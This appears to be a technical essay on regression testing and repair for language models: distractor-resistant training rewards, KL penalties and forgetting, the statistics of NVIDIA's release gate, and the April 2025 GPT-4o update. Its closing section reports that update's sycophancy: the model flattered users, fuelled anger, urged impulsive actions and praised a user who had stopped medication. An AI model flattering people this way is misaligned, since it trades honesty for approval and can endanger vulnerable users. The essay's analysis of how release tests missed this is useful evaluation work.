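One version of reinforcement learning rewarded mainly the correct final answer, as judged by another language model. The other added the Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), which the model earned by copying or paraphrasing the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning. The judge checked this part against the known source.

| Model and distractor | No repair | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Answer reward | Answer reward and RARE |
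|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, documents | 35.7 | 34.8 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, chat | 34.8 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard negative | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Llama-8B, documents | 11.6 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-8B, chat | 23.0 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
| Llama-8B, hard negative | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, documents | 45.5 | 45.6 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
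| Qwen3-30B, chat | 49.4 | 48.6 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, hard negative | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

(The paper prints 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with RARE and random documents, but the 11 scores in that row give 44.7. The Qwen models also start from different scores here than in the first table, so the gains cannot be set directly against the losses there.)

RARE gave the best average in every row, but on the 30B model it beat the answer reward alone by at most 2.1 points, a difference small enough that a second training run might change it. With only an answer reward, a model that ignores the documents and answers from memory gets the same reward as one that uses them, and a model misled by a distractor gets the same reward as one that doesn't know the answer. RARE distinguishes these cases, and during training it reduced the share of reasoning that followed a distractor. It also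 raised scores on clean questions. But it needs a known source for each training question, and it did not remove the weakness to distractors. After the training, Llama-8B scored 23.9 to 26.5 with distractors, still below its average of 32.4 on clean questions before the training.

### Why fine-tuning mostly made things worse

Supervised fine-tuning lowered both Qwen models' scores on all 11 test sets with each of three kinds of distractor. Llama-8B improved with hard negatives and got worse with random chat. With random documents, its harmonic mean fell because its score on the shop task dropped from 1.7 to 1.1, but its ordinary average rose from 36.2 to 41.3.

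Lee and colleagues attribute the losses to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys a model's existing skills. Fine-tuning changes parameters that serve many tasks, and it makes the model's output more like someone else's text, including wording unrelated to ignoring distractors. The model cannot have lacked information about the right sources, since the fine-tuning examples included the references.

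Forgetting is a plausible explanation, but the experiment does not isolate it. The learning rate was ten times as high in fine-tuning as in reinforcement learning, so larger steps may account for some of the damage.

### Corrupted instructions in the training data

Fine-tuning on noisy text is not always harmful. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) started from base models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They corrupted the instructions in a training set of 122,806 examples in six ways: deleting function words such as "the", deleting words at random, and shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words. Each method except function-word deletion affected about a quarter of the words in an instruction. They left the material that the instruction applied to, such as a paragraph to summarise, intact.

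They trained each model on versions of the set with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions corrupted, then tested it on both clean and corrupted instructions. The table gives accuracy on BBH, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, first with clean instructions and then with all of them corrupted.

| Model | Before tuning | Tuned on clean instructions | Tuned with half corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
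| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66.7 / 54.9 | 66.8 / 50.6 | 67.0 / 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.5 / 55.0 | 63.0 / 56.5 | 62.7 / 56.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 82.7 / 68.1 | 83.8 / 70.8 | 83.3 / 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.3 / 68.1 | 81.8 / 70.1 | 81.2 / 70.6 |

Tuning Qwen-2.5-7B on clean instructions left its clean score almost unchanged but lowered its noisy score by 4.3 points, a robustness regression. Corrupting half of the training instructions prevented this regression but did not make the model more robust than it had been before tuning. For the other three models, tuning on half-corrupted instead of clean instructions changed the noisy score by at most half a point.

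The benefit is therefore real in one case and small elsewhere. Corrupting every instruction helped Llama-3.1-70B a little more on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Its score rose from 71.4 to 72.8 on noisy instructions and from 78.1 to 78.6 on clean ones. It also made three of the four models more truthful and informative on TruthfulQA. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that the noise acts as a regulariser, as it does in training on noisy images, by discouraging the model from relying on exact wording.

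Some of the corruptions are unsuitable for a gate because they change the task. In one example, a question about the "correct" order of adjectives became a question about the "following" order, with no order given. The results on GSM8K are also hard to interpret because scores rose as the share of corrupted test instructions increased from 25% to 100%.

### The KL penalty

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often add a regulariser that keeps the model close to a reference model, usually a copy from before the training. Training then maximises

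expected reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y) is the reference's probability for the same answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which AugMix also uses to compare outputs:

KL(π‖π_ref) = sum over all answers y of π(y) · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

The divergence is large when the new model often gives answers that the reference rarely gives. The coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Lee and colleagues included this penalty in their training objective for reinforcement learning.

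Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the reference gives the right one a probability of 0.2. The reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. If p is the new probability of the right answer, training maximises

p − β · [p · log(p/0.2) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/0.8)].

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = (0.2/0.8) · e^(1/β).

The reward multiplies the odds of the right answer by e^(1/β). This holds for any number of answers because, as *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out, an answer's new probability is proportional to its reference probability times e^(reward/β).

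| β | New probability of the right answer | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.27 |

A large β keeps the model close to where it started, so it learns little. The penalty also protects what the model has already learned, because it slows good and bad changes equally. Suppose the judge mistakenly rewards the wrong answer, and the reference gives that answer a probability of 0.2. The middle column is then the probability of the wrong answer. The probability of the right answer falls from 0.8 to 0.6 with β = 1, and to 0.07 with β = 0.25.

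### Distance from the starting model and forgetting

The example concerns a single question, but forgetting usually affects tasks outside the new training data. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide evidence linking the two in *RL's Razor*. They used either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to train a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. When both methods reached similar skill on the new task, reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

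Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty, so the penalty cannot explain the difference. They attribute it to reinforcement learning working with answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model gives two right answers, A and B, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the balance between A and B, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the KL from the old model is log(1/0.4), about 0.92. If the model is instead trained on someone else's examples, which always give B, it must move all its probability to B, and the KL is log(1/0.1), about 2.30, even though both trained models are always right. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning reaches the always-right model with the smallest KL.

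They tested the link on a small network that learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on pictures of clothing. The KL divergence between the old and new networks, measured only on digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training runs, while measures of how far the parameters had moved explained 34% to 58%. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that KL divergence matters more than the training method.

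In the language models, KL explained 71% of the variation, so it is a useful warning sign that doesn't require testing old skills, but it can't replace those tests. The result uses KL(π_ref‖π), which reverses the order of the models in the usual penalty, although the usual order did nearly as well in the digit experiment, at 93%.

However, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that KL does not fully predict forgetting, and that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal structure but learned the new task more slowly. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning can forget less than reinforcement learning in a simple simulation where the starting model favours one kind of answer. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) notes that such comparisons depend on both each method's objective and what it is trained to match.

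A KL penalty can also help supervised fine-tuning. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on five writing tasks. They tried several values of β, with and without replay, which mixes in text similar to the original training data. In the table, forgetting is the average drop on six general benchmarks, and learning is the average gain in a score for how closely the model's text matches the target text. The two are on different scales.

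| β | Forgetting | Learning | Forgetting with replay | Learning with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The smallest penalty nearly halved forgetting without reducing learning. Larger penalties reduced forgetting further but also reduced learning. Replay, which here meant adding one passage of web text for each training example, removed about two-thirds of the forgetting even without a penalty. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also found the least forgetting when it combined replay with a KL penalty, and concludes that learning a new task need not cause forgetting if the training objective includes past data.

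Another way to ease the conflict is to penalise fewer kinds of change. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a penalty that preserves the relative probabilities of correct answers without limiting their total probability.

A fine-tuned model's distance from its starting model may also be a sign of a behavioural regression. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), safety and helpfulness scores both fell as fine-tuning moved models further from their starting point.

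### Choosing and checking a repair

When a candidate fails a perturbed test, the developer should find the cause before retraining. Rerunning the baseline can reveal a faulty test, and reading the negative flips can show what kind of mistake the candidate makes. If the candidate also fails the clean versions, it has probably lost the underlying skill, and training it to ignore distractors may not restore that skill. If its reasoning relies on the distractor, the problem is more likely its choice of sources. Testing checkpoints from each stage of training shows when the score fell. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the scores before and after instruction tuning suggest that the tuning caused the drop.

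Knowing the cause of a regression narrows the choice of repair. If the model follows distractors, the developer can reward it for finding the right source, provided the developer knows the sources for the training questions. If the model has become too dependent on exact wording, the developer can train it on noisy instructions. If it has lost skills, the developer can try a KL penalty, replay, distillation from the old model or weight averaging. Sometimes changing the product is enough. For example, Lee and colleagues recommend putting the question after any retrieved text, since their models did worst when random chat followed the question.

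The developer should then change only one thing and retrain. If the learning rate and the training method change together, as they did in the comparison of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on NoisyInstruct, nobody can tell which one caused the difference. As with negative flips, a run that changes only the random seed shows how much the perturbed score varies by chance.

The gate has to rerun the clean and perturbed tests on the retrained model, along with tests of skills that the repair did not target. It also has to measure performance on the new task, because a repair can look safe if it teaches the model very little, as β = 0.1 did in Riemer and colleagues' experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this mistake by training dozens of models and comparing how much was forgotten by those that performed equally well on the new task.

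Developers must also run the tests on the model they intend to use. In the experiments of Riemer and colleagues, β = 0.001 with one replay passage per example caused an average loss of 2.8 points. That would pass if the tolerance for forgetting were 3 points, but the 14-billion-parameter model lost 5.3 points and would fail. For that model, β = 0.01 with three passages per example was a better choice because it caused no forgetting and still raised the learning score by 2.1 points.

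As with image corruptions, developers should keep some perturbations out of training. NoisyInstruct takes its distractors from different sources than NoisyBench but uses the same three kinds, and Alajrami and colleagues used the same six corruptions in training and testing, so neither study shows how a repaired model handles a kind of noise it was not trained on. A developer could train on random documents and chat, and keep hard negatives for the gate. Mixtures would also make a good held-out test, since all three distractors together hurt performance more than any one alone, even at the same total length. The developer should also save some unused items for the final candidate, because each new attempt at the same test is another chance to pass by luck.

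## NVIDIA's release gate and the statistics behind a pass or a fail

Whether a repaired model passes the gate depends on the gate's decision rule as well as on the repair. NVIDIA has published a complete rule for NeMo Evaluator, its software for testing language models. *Implementing Quality Gates* describes a program that compares a candidate with a baseline on several benchmarks and prints GO, NO-GO or INCONCLUSIVE. With short benchmarks, this simple rule will often block a good candidate or pass a bad one by chance.

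### How the gate reaches a verdict

The developer runs the same benchmarks on the baseline and candidate models and saves a score for every question. The program matches benchmarks by name and questions by number. If a model answered each question several times, the program first averages its scores for each question, as NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format* explains. It then subtracts the baseline's average score from the candidate's and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference.

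A policy file lists the benchmarks that the developer requires and assigns each to a tier. Critical and supporting benchmarks can both block a release, though supporting ones usually have a larger tolerance. Advisory benchmarks appear in the report but never affect the verdict. NVIDIA gives this sample policy for quantised models, which store their parameters less precisely to save memory:

| Benchmark | Subject | Tier | Largest allowed fall |
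|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning | critical | 1 point |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | critical | 1 point |
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | critical | 1 point, and 2% of the baseline's score if that score is below 15% |
| AA-Omniscience | factual knowledge | critical | 1 point |
| SciCode | scientific programming | supporting | 1.5 points |
| AA-LCR | reasoning over long documents | supporting | 1.5 points |
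| IFEval | following instructions | advisory | never blocks |

The extra limit for AIME is a relative tolerance. A one-point fall is minor for a model that scores 80%, but it is a tenth of the score for a model at 10%. With a baseline of 10%, the relative limit allows a fall of only 0.2 points. This limit is extremely strict because AIME 2025 has just 30 questions. Even if each model answers every question 16 times, and the baseline gets 48 of the 480 answers right, a candidate that gets 47 right exceeds the limit.

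Each benchmark receives one of four statuses:

- PASS: the fall, if any, is within the tolerance.
- BREACH: the fall exceeds the absolute or the relative tolerance.
- INSUFFICIENT EVIDENCE: there are fewer than ten matched questions, or the scores for individual questions are missing.
- MISSING: the policy requires the benchmark, but the program can't find results for it.

A BREACH or MISSING result on any critical or supporting benchmark makes the verdict NO-GO. If there is neither, but at least one of these benchmarks has INSUFFICIENT EVIDENCE, the verdict is INCONCLUSIVE. Otherwise it is GO. A benchmark that the policy doesn't list gets the default tier and tolerance, so its results can also block a release.

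NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent in two places. First, it treats a fall that exceeds the tolerance but is not statistically significant as insufficient evidence, yet its definition of that status mentions only missing scores and fewer than ten questions. Under the definitions, a fall of 1.5 points on 198 questions is a BREACH, however wide the confidence interval. Second, one sample policy requires AIME, but the sample run that follows has no AIME results and still prints GO, when it should print NO-GO under the stated rules. Developers should therefore test the gate before relying on it, for example by deleting a required result.

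### Tolerances and McNemar's test

NeMo Evaluator's companion program for investigating a single benchmark uses McNemar's test (1947), according to NVIDIA's *Comparing Evaluation Runs*. The test considers only questions that only one of the two models got right. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, describes the exact version. Let c be the number of questions that only the baseline got right (the negative flips) and b the number that only the candidate got right. If the models are equally good, each of these b + c questions is equally likely to favour either one. The p-value is the probability that b + c fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed results.

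A tolerance limits the size of a fall, while McNemar's test asks whether chance could easily explain it. The two can disagree, as these invented results show:

| | Short benchmark | Long benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 198 | 12,000 |
| Only the baseline right | 13 | 648 |
| Only the candidate right | 7 | 552 |
| Fall in accuracy | 3.0 points | 0.8 points |
| Chance of at least this many losses if the models are equal | 13% | 0.3% |
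| Gate with a 1-point tolerance | BREACH | PASS |

On the short benchmark, the fall is three times the tolerance but could easily be due to chance. With 20 changed answers, 15 would have to go from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, a fall of five points, for the result to be significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test. On the long benchmark, the fall is almost certainly real, but the developer decided in advance to accept a loss of this size.

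The companion program prints BLOCK only if a fall is both significant and larger than a tolerance, which is 5 points by default. A significant but smaller fall gets a warning. If the benchmark has too few questions to detect a fall of the chosen size, the result is INCONCLUSIVE. NVIDIA recommends running the gate first, then using the companion program to examine any benchmark that fails.

### Adding a perturbed test to the policy

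None of NVIDIA's sample policies includes a benchmark with noisy inputs. Under any of them, a model could become much worse at handling typing errors and still get a GO. But the gate needs only a benchmark's name and its scores, so a developer can save the results on misspelt questions as a separate benchmark. For GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the rule might be:

*Both models answer the original questions and one fixed set of misspelt copies, with the same errors in the same places. The candidate's accuracy may fall by at most 1 point on the originals and by at most 3 points on the misspelt copies. Both tests are critical, and if either is missing, the candidate fails.*

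This rule would fail candidate B, the invented model from the first section whose perturbed score was 4 points below the baseline's, and pass candidate C. The previous sections explain how to choose the typing errors. The 3-point tolerance is based on the number of questions, as the calculations below show.

### How many questions a one-point tolerance needs

Give each question a value of −1 if only the baseline got it right, +1 if only the candidate did, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the change in accuracy. If the models are equally good and a share d of the answers changes between right and wrong, the values have mean 0 and variance d. Over n questions, the standard error of the average is therefore

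√(d/n).

Suppose d is 10%, which is realistic because Yan and colleagues found that two copies of the same image classifier differed on 10.4% of pictures. GPQA Diamond, the most widely used version of GPQA, has 198 questions, so the standard error is √(0.10/198) = 0.0225, or about 2.2 points.

The tolerance of 1 point is thus less than half a standard error. In a normal distribution, a result falls at least that far below the mean 33% of the time, so a candidate that is exactly as good as its baseline will breach the tolerance about once in three tries. (The true figure is nearer 37%, because accuracy changes in whole questions and a net loss of two out of 198 is already 1.01 points.)

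To reduce these false breaches to 5%, the tolerance has to be 1.645 standard errors:

1.645 × √(0.10/n) = 0.01, so n ≈ 2,700.

NVIDIA's sample result for MMLU-Pro covers 12,000 questions, which is enough to keep the standard error to about 0.3 points and false breaches to less than one in a thousand tries. So although the sample policy sets the same tolerances for MMLU-Pro and GPQA, they are not equally strict in practice.

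NVIDIA also publishes a guide to the smallest drop in score that a test can detect 80% of the time at a 5% significance level. The guide lists 12.5 percentage points for 50 "discordant pairs", meaning questions on which the models disagree, and 2.8 points for 1,000. But these figures match the formula only if 50 and 1,000 are the total numbers of questions and 10% of answers change. The mistake affects NVIDIA's estimate for HumanEval, which has 164 questions. NVIDIA expects about 16 answers to change and concludes that the test can reliably detect only drops of about 22 points or more. The correct figure is about 7 points, which is still far larger than the gate's tolerance.

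### Non-inferiority testing

Under a simple tolerance rule, a candidate gets the benefit of the doubt whenever its measured fall is small. If its true loss equals the tolerance, it passes about half the time, no matter how many questions the test has. Non-inferiority testing, a method from clinical trials, requires the candidate to prove that its loss is smaller than a chosen margin. The candidate passes only if

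measured change − 1.645 × standard error > −margin.

The left side is the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. A candidate whose true loss equals the margin now passes only 5% of the time. An equally good candidate may also fail, if the test is too short to rule out a larger loss. The probability that it passes is the test's power. To give it 80% power, the margin has to cover 1.645 standard errors for the confidence limit and another 0.842 for bad luck in the measurement:

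n = 0.10 × [(1.645 + 0.842)/0.01]² ≈ 6,200.

The table applies both rules to an equally good candidate, with a tolerance or margin of 1 point and 10% of answers changing.

| Questions | Standard error (points) | Fails the simple tolerance rule | Passes the non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 2.2 | 33% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 16% | 26% |
| 2,700 | 0.6 | 5% | 50% |
| 6,200 | 0.4 | 0.6% | 80% |
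| 12,000 | 0.3 | 0.03% | 97% |

On 198 questions, a candidate would have to score 2.7 points higher than the baseline to show that it had not lost 1 point. A developer can add questions or accept a wider margin, which would need to be about 5.6 points for 198 questions at 80% power.

The same calculation gives the 3-point tolerance for misspelt GSM8K questions. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and misspellings will probably make more answers change. If 20% change, the standard error is 1.2 points and the smallest margin that can be tested with 80% power is 3.1 points. Testing a 1-point margin at the same power would require about 12,400 questions.

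A failed non-inferiority test does not prove that the candidate is worse. If the whole interval is below −margin, the loss is too large and the developer should reject or repair the candidate. If the interval includes −margin, the result is inconclusive and the developer needs more questions. The software library *paired-eval* similarly distinguishes results that rule out an effect of a stated size from results that are uninformative. NVIDIA's gate already calculates a confidence interval, so it could apply these rules with little extra work. Its two-sided 95% interval is slightly stricter and would raise the number of questions needed from 6,200 to about 7,800.

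In a guide to comparing machine-learning models, Williams (2026) recommends Bayesian methods because of well-known problems with significance tests. A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that the true drop in accuracy exceeds the tolerance. If measured accuracy falls by 1.5 points on 198 questions, and the developer had no prior expectation about the size of the change, that probability is about 59%. It is easier to act on than a p-value, but a firm answer still requires as many questions.

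### Several benchmarks at once

Each extra benchmark gives a good candidate another chance to fail. The sample policy for quantised models has six benchmarks that can block a release. If each has a 5% chance of a false breach and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false breach is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. The real chance would be higher because GPQA and AIME have few questions. If each model answers each question once and 10% of answers change, an equally good candidate has about a 60% chance of failing at least one of those two benchmarks.

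A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With six benchmarks and an overall rate of 5%, each benchmark may have a false-breach rate of at most 0.83%, which requires about 5,700 questions per benchmark at a 1-point tolerance. Holm's method is less conservative. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result that is no longer significant.

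Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's method to the 36 pairwise comparisons among nine models' published MMLU scores. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. By the usual approximation, all three would have been significant without the correction. Only the total scores were public, so Chandrahas could not pair the models' answers question by question, which might have shown more of the gaps to be significant.

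Developers who compare many checkpoints face the same problem. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, analyses any number of language models in a single statistical model. The paper compares six language models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and concludes that claims about their ranking are reliable only if the analysis both pairs results by question and corrects for multiple comparisons.

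Non-inferiority tests need no such correction if a candidate has to pass all of them. A candidate that has lost more than the margin on one benchmark can be released only if it wrongly passes that benchmark, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, requiring a pass on every benchmark also rejects more good candidates. With 80% power on each of six benchmarks, an equally good candidate passes all six only 26% of the time. Raising that rate to 80% would take about 11,800 questions per benchmark, which helps explain why developers prefer simple tolerances.

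### How retries defeat a gate

Repeated attempts make it easier for a bad candidate to pass. Suppose a developer keeps training new candidates, each of which is truly 2 points worse than the baseline, and tests them on 198 questions with a 1-point tolerance. A candidate passes if its measured score is at least 1 point better than its true level. That is again less than half a standard error, so the chance is about 33%. If the errors in the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of five candidates passes is

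1 − 0.67⁵ ≈ 0.86.

The gate has then failed in its purpose, although every run followed the rule.

The errors will not be fully independent if every candidate is tested on the same questions and compared with the same baseline scores. If the baseline scored high on those questions by luck, all the candidates will look worse. If every candidate has the same error, five attempts are no more likely to succeed than one, so the true chance is between 33% and 86%. Reusing questions also creates the risk that a developer who studies the failures and adjusts the training to fix them will improve the score on those questions without improving the model in general.

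Fresh questions prevent this overfitting, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of a false pass. With new questions each time, the errors are closer to independent, and that chance is closer to 86%. The developer also needs to count the attempts and apply a stricter standard to each. In a non-inferiority test, allowing a 1% chance of a false pass on each of five attempts keeps the total chance at or below 5%. This takes about 10,000 questions per attempt for 80% power with a 1-point margin.

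A developer can run fewer questions by keeping one long test in reserve for a candidate that has passed the short one. If the reserved test has 2,700 questions, a candidate that is 2 points worse passes it about 5% of the time. The chance that one of five such candidates passes the short test and then the reserved one is about 0.86 × 0.05, or 4%. This works only if the developer uses the reserved test once.

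A retry after a real repair is reasonable, since the new candidate may be better, but automated pipelines make it easy to mistakenly treat a pass on the fifth attempt as if it were a pass on the first. NVIDIA's *CI Regression Gate* describes a check that runs whenever someone proposes a change to shared code. The sample version uses 50 GSM8K questions, each answered twice, and a 5-point tolerance. Red Hat describes a similar check for its EvalHub system in a June 2026 guide. That check runs when a proposed change affects the model, the prompts or the evaluation settings, and a failure blocks the change. Neither workflow limits the number of attempts. In Red Hat's example, the evaluation settings are in the same code repository as the prompts, so one proposal can change both the system and its test. A careful developer would require separate approval for changes to the test.

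### Repeated runs and other sources of chance

Random sampling can also change a model's answers from one run to the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates this variation from the variation due to the choice of questions. If each model answers every question K times, the smallest difference that a test can detect with 80% power and a 5% significance level is

2.80 × √[(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/n].

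Here ω² measures how much the true difference between the models varies from question to question, and σ_A² and σ_B² measure the randomness in each model's answers. Repeated runs reduce only the last two terms.

In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the number of runs per question (K) from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller uses 1/9 for ω², but the stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the figures to 12.9 and 6.8. With 1/12, the smallest detectable difference would still be 5.7 points with unlimited runs, so the developer would need more questions to detect a smaller one.

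The earlier assumption that 10% of answers change also looks optimistic, because a model's answers vary randomly between runs. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so two runs of the same model would differ on a third of them. With 198 questions and a 1-point tolerance, the model would fail a comparison against itself 40% of the time. Averaging ten runs on each side lowers this to 22%. A developer can measure the real figure by running the baseline through the gate as its own candidate.

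Several of the experiments in earlier sections removed the randomness by making the model always choose its most probable next word. Miller advises against this unless users will run the model that way. If the model normally gets one question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, their scores would become 100% and 0%. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs cannot reduce it.

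Nine misspelt versions of 100 questions make 900 test items, but these are not independent, because a hard question is likely to be hard in every version. Miller recommends treating such groups as clusters when calculating the standard error. Clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. If the results of the nine versions had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the 900 items would carry as much information as 180 independent ones, so new questions would add more information than new misspellings of old ones.

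None of these steps measures how much scores vary between training runs, which requires retraining with different random seeds. But a long test of one checkpoint is enough to decide whether to release it.

### Probes as an early warning

A test with thousands of questions and several runs is too slow to repeat every few hours during training. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) instead train a small network, called a probe, to predict from a language model's internal activity whether the model will answer a question correctly. This is much faster because the model only has to process the question, not write out an answer.

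The researchers had a checkpoint of OLMo3-7B, an open model, answer training questions from six benchmarks eight times each, then trained the probe to predict the share of correct answers. On new questions, the probe's average AUROC was 0.79. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a question the model usually gets right than to one it usually gets wrong, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on an early checkpoint still scored about 0.75 on the final one. Evaluating a checkpoint with the probe took about 3 minutes instead of 47, but the preparation took 8.4 hours, so the method saves time only after about a dozen evaluations.

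The researchers also tested whether the probe would notice a damaged model by adding random noise to the model's parameters.

| Checkpoint | Actual score (%) | Predicted score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.8 | 51.6 |
| Weaker noise | 45.9 | 50.4 |
| Stronger noise | 29.2 | 45.6 |

The probe predicted a larger drop for the larger loss but greatly underestimated both, predicting drops of 1.2 and 6.0 points when the real losses were 3.9 and 20.5. At that rate, a 1-point regression would appear as about 0.3 points, which is smaller than the probe's error on the undamaged model. The AUROC stayed above 0.75 even with the stronger noise because it measures only how well the probe ranks questions. A probe can rank them well while greatly overestimating the average.

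Liu and colleagues give no error bars. They also added noise to the model's parameters rather than to the questions, so the experiment does not show whether a probe would detect growing sensitivity to typing errors. A developer could find out by training a probe on misspelt questions. For now, a falling prediction is a reason to run the full test early, but the test is still needed when the prediction holds steady.

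## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests and was withdrawn in April 2025

Even a gate with precise scores can pass a bad candidate if none of its tests covers what has gone wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after good results in automated tests and a trial with users. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them at the expense of honesty or the users' own interests.

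OpenAI's fullest account of the update is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. It reports that the new model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. In one, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them.

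This was a behavioural regression. OpenAI reported no loss of accuracy on misspelt or otherwise noisy inputs.

### The checks before release

OpenAI builds each ChatGPT update from many small changes to training. It tests the changes separately, combines them in a single model and checks that model before launch. One check is an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users.

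| Check | What it covered | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | evidence for or against launch |
| Safety evaluations | mainly harm by malicious users, but also answers about suicide and health | could block a launch |
| Hallucination and deception tests | false or misleading answers | mostly tracked progress |
| Frontier-risk tests and red teaming | severe risks such as cyberattacks, and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave | part of the safety review for the most advanced models and risky new products |
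| Expert testing | how the model felt in conversation | advice |
| A/B test | thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences, usage | evidence for or against launch |

The blocking tests mostly covered people who set out to do harm. Sycophancy can harm users who have no bad intentions, so those tests were unlikely to detect it.

The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees to describe how the company chose the model. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores for A/B tests. Employees called the winning version HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

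### How separate improvements may have combined

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several weighted signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, including changes to memory and the freshness of the data, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

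A hypothetical example shows how changes that look harmless separately can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.80 and a flattering one 0.60, so the frank answer leads by 0.20. Two changes to the rewards each cut that lead by 0.12. With either change alone, the frank answer still leads by 0.08 and training favours it. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.04 and training makes flattery more probable. A KL penalty would limit the shift but not reverse its direction. Testing each change separately would therefore not have been enough, even with a good test for sycophancy.

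OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish the signals' weights or an experiment that removed one change at a time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its teams reached much the same conclusion. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, adds that the training setup had grown more complex faster than the accompanying tests.

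OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Lambert points out that testing for this would require simulated users with different histories, and that no set of them could cover everyone.

### Why the checks missed it

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, even though the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI was also researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the release process.

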